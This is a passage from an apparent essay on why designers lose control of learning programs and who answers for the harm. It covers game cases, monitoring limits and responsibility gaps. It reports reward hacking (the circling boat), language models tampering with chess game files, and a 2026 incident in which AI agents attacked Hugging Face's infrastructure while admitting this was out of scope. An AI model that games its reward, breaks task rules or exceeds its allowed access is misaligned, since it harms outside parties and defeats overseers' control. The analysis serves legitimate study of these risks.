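| Hide-and-seek | Partly kept, since some hiders simply ran away | Several strategies lost | Kept, by watching | Kept, after each exploit appeared |
| Boat race | Lost | Lost, including the result | Kept | Kept |
| Coin | Lost, despite a correct reward | Lost once the coin moved | Partly kept | Kept, once a test revealed the fault |
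| Language models at chess | Partly kept, since some broke a stated rule | Lost, except for rough rates | Partly kept | Kept in the test |

In every case the designers could not fully predict what their program would do, but for different reasons. Tesauro could not foresee TD-Gammon's moves because the program judged positions better than almost anyone. OpenAI could have foreseen that the boat would circle by timing how quickly the targets reappeared, but nobody thought to do so. More careful checking might have prevented that surprise, but a designer who wants superhuman play has to accept moves they can't foresee.

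Explaining a program's behaviour can mean saying what result it is working toward, or why it chose one action over another. Anyone who watched the boat and the score could see why it circled, without examining its network. TD-Gammon's aim was obvious, but it was not obvious why it chose a particular move.

Whether the designers got what they wanted depends mostly on the program's goal. The checkers, backgammon, Go and chess programs played to win, as their designers intended, and most of the surprises were welcome. The last column looks reassuring for nearly every program, but this is due more to the nature of games than to the programs.

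### Unforeseen moves and expected results

A beginner who plays chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, can predict that the program will win but not which move it will make next. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains that as a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its exact actions and surer of the outcome. The term comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story.

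Arbital distinguishes the two kinds of expectation with a hypothetical second program called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer estimates the probability that Deep Blue would choose each legal move. RandomBlue then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations of both programs on any single move, but expects their games to end very differently.

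Suppose the observer, playing against the program, thinks a natural move would give the program a 60% chance of winning and a strange move 45%. If Deep Blue plays the strange move, it must have rated that move above all the others, so the observer has probably underrated the move and should expect a harder game. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it picked the move by chance, so the observer has no reason to revise the 45% and can expect an easier game.

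The commentators who at first thought move 37 was a mistake were treating AlphaGo somewhat like RandomBlue. AlphaGo had already won its first game against Lee, so they had more likely misjudged the move.

This inference holds only if the program judges the position better than the observer does. Samuel admired a surprising move by his checkers program, but the move would have let Nealey draw. KataGo was far stronger than any person in ordinary play, but an observer who saw it let an opponent surround its ring of stones would have been right to call that a blunder. In a very simple game such as tic-tac-toe, the observer may have nothing to be uncertain about, because no player can be stronger than someone who knows perfect play.

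### When the goal is wrong

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win. The beginner's forecast also depends on knowing this goal, and would be useless if Deep Blue were playing give-away chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. People can therefore expect a good result from a strong program only if it has the goal they want.

The boat broke this condition from the start. An observer who knew how OpenAI had trained the agent could have correctly forecast a high score with some confidence, but would have been wrong to expect it to finish the race. A more skilled agent would have made matters worse by circling more efficiently. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses the boat alongside King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for when everything he touched turned to gold. He warns that even when a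 stand-in goal is almost right, the best possible result by that goal could be disastrous by the true one.

The coin agent is more troubling, because a designer who checked its reward would have found nothing wrong. Its preference for going right came from training and appeared nowhere in its code, so the researchers had to run experiments to find it. AlphaGo's search, by contrast, compares moves by their estimated chance of winning, so its designers could see from the code what it selects moves for, even though the estimates come from an opaque network.

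According to the Arbital article *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who builds a program more capable than themselves has to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. The coin agent had a record of good results, so such a record is not an adequate basis for approval.

When language models played chess, a user who expected a capable model to find some way to win could have been right and still not gotten a game of chess. Gabriel distinguishes a system that follows instructions from one that does what its user intends. A model that tampered under Palisade's original prompt arguably followed the instruction but did not do what its user intended.

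People also need a standard that existed before the result to call a goal wrong. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that people can describe almost any harmful outcome as unintended after seeing it. The boat example meets this requirement, because OpenAI had expected the score to reflect progress in the race. Box surfing is less clear. The hide-and-seek researchers had not considered it before it appeared, and they then kept it in the experiment, so it is poor evidence that they had lost control of the goal.

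### Understanding that comes too late

A reader's comment under Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its calculations on paper. This is right in principle, but it would take a person too long. A second copy of Deep Blue would do the work much faster, and the same shortcut, running a copy of the opponent, helped the program that attacked KataGo.

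Wiener took little comfort in the thought that people may eventually understand any machine they build, again because of time. He blamed much of the danger on people and machines working on "two distinct time scales". He added that the same kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers act together at very different speeds, whichever is slower.

Understanding can guide a correction only if it arrives before the damage is done:

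time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is done

The sorcerer's apprentice knows he is in trouble and that magic could stop the broom. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

An off switch removes the second term, because an operator can stop a machine without understanding it. But the operator still has to notice that something is wrong. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) describes two situations in which a person cannot supervise a running machine. The machine may have information that the operator lacks, or it may handle too many variables too quickly, as a computer does when it controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building or runs a nuclear power plant. Stopping the machine also has to be safe, and switching off a power plant's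 controls is much riskier than abandoning a game.

Losing a board game does no lasting damage, and the players can set up the pieces and start again. TD-Gammon's apparent mistake over an opening roll of 2-1 did so little harm that players could wait more than a decade for a better answer.

The rules of a board game also make the program wait its turn and limit it to a known list of actions. Großmann distinguishes synchronous monitoring, which checks an action before it runs, from asynchronous monitoring, which reviews it afterwards. In chess or Go, an official can easily check each move before play continues. But checking that a move is legal does not show whether it is good. KataGo's moves into the ring trap were all legal, and its own estimates gave little warning of the danger.

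A system that acts in the world may take many actions before anyone reviews the first. Großmann reports that sending suspicious actions to a person improves detection but is difficult on a large scale. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in an hour and an automatic monitor flags 1% of them. A person who spends two minutes on each flagged action needs 200 minutes to review that hour of work. If the agent has to wait for the reviews, it loses most of its speed, and if it doesn't, the reviews may come too late.

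The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a clear warning may not be enough. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, classed the break-in as a misalignment incident in an investigation cited by Großmann. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible, other agents were doing it, and they should continue. Part of the explanation was therefore available in plain English during the attack, but it could have helped only if a person or another program had read it and stepped in before the next command ran.

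Mistakes also do more harm outside a game. Game programs learn largely by losing, often over millions of games. Matthias points out that a machine that keeps learning by trial and error while people use it will inevitably make some mistakes that affect them. He imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting. People can tolerate such errors while the lift improves. At the other extreme, Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ended humanity. Wiener's machine for launching nuclear weapons belongs at that end, but most machines are much closer to the lift.

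Designers can lose control of systems outside games in the same ways they lost control of game programs. The designer of a lift, for example, can reward the wrong thing, or train the system only in conditions where the right and wrong goals lead to the same behaviour. How often this happens in games is a poor guide to how often it will happen elsewhere. Outside games, designers also lose the ease of starting again.

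Games can also exaggerate the danger. An agent that plays millions of rounds in a simulator has many chances to find faults that real physics does not have, like the one behind box surfing. Designers of real systems can also restrict what those systems can do. Großmann accepts that a system can achieve a narrow, well-specified goal under restricted conditions, but argues that nobody can guarantee good behaviour under open-ended ones. He relies partly on proofs that no general procedure can verify every possible system. As he says, these are worst-case results and do not show that every restricted system is hard to check.

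Language-model chess is an intermediate case between acting only within a game and acting in the outside world, because the access that lets a model change the game's files may also let it reach other systems.

### Who answers for a learning machine?

If nobody at DeepMind deserves the credit for finding move 37, perhaps nobody deserves the blame when a learning machine does harm. Having nobody to blame would matter more than having no inventor for a move, because a victim may want an explanation or compensation.

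Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer tells the operator what to expect, and the operator takes over responsibility for using it. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.

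A learning machine does not fit this division, because its behaviour depends partly on what happens after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from its camera images which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias argues that as programmers rely more on such methods, they stop being coders and become creators of "software organisms" that they cannot fully check. He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed. He calls this the responsibility gap, and he doubts that society will avoid it by giving up the machines.

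Daniel Tigard rejects this conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, where he describes responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's main argument as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, the demand to blame someone is mistaken, so there is still no gap.

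The argument works better for blame than for the other things a victim may want. Danaher describes a European Commission report that distinguishes having nobody to blame from having nobody to give a public account or pay damages. A victim who accepts that nobody is to blame may still need damages to pay hospital bills.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, does not rule out such gaps, but finds it unclear when they occur and sees little reason to worry if they do. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks. She cannot control the vehicle or predict its behaviour with any precision, but she is to blame for her carelessness if it injures bystanders. So a gap can arise only when everyone involved has taken due care and nobody meant any harm. This also answers the fear that gaps would let people act carelessly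 without consequences. Königs also questions whether people must be blameworthy before they can fairly be made to pay for damage they have caused.

Another reply assigns responsibility according to people's roles. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that developers and users have a duty to consider what might go wrong with the systems they build or use. It compares them to a driver with epilepsy who injures a cyclist during a seizure. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but chose to drive knowing the risk. The chapter still allows for a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Goetze (2022), however, calls legal liability schemes and enforceable professional standards workarounds that leave the conceptual problem unsolved.

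The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these positions because, unlike a lost game, it had a victim. OpenAI could follow Matthias and argue that its staff had not chosen the target and could not have predicted the agents' route to it. This is a weak excuse, because the company was testing models on cybersecurity tasks with some safeguards switched off, and researchers had been publishing examples of models breaking out of their assigned tasks since early 2025. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen this kind of attack on an outside system, though perhaps not its details, and the role-based view requires only that. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it also could not pass responsibility to a separate user.

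Whether OpenAI also deserves blame depends on the precautions it took. Großmann notes that negligence law judges an action by what people could have known beforehand, not just by its outcome. If OpenAI took all reasonable care to isolate the test, it could be blameless on Königs's account, which would leave a gap of the kind Matthias described. OpenAI could still owe Hugging Face a full account of what happened and payment for any damage.

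Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because a machine could spare people the burden of a tragic choice, such as which of two patients to save. Nobody at OpenAI faced a choice like that. The remaining gap in this case is narrow, and each published incident narrows it further by making it harder for the next developer to say that nobody could have foreseen the problem.
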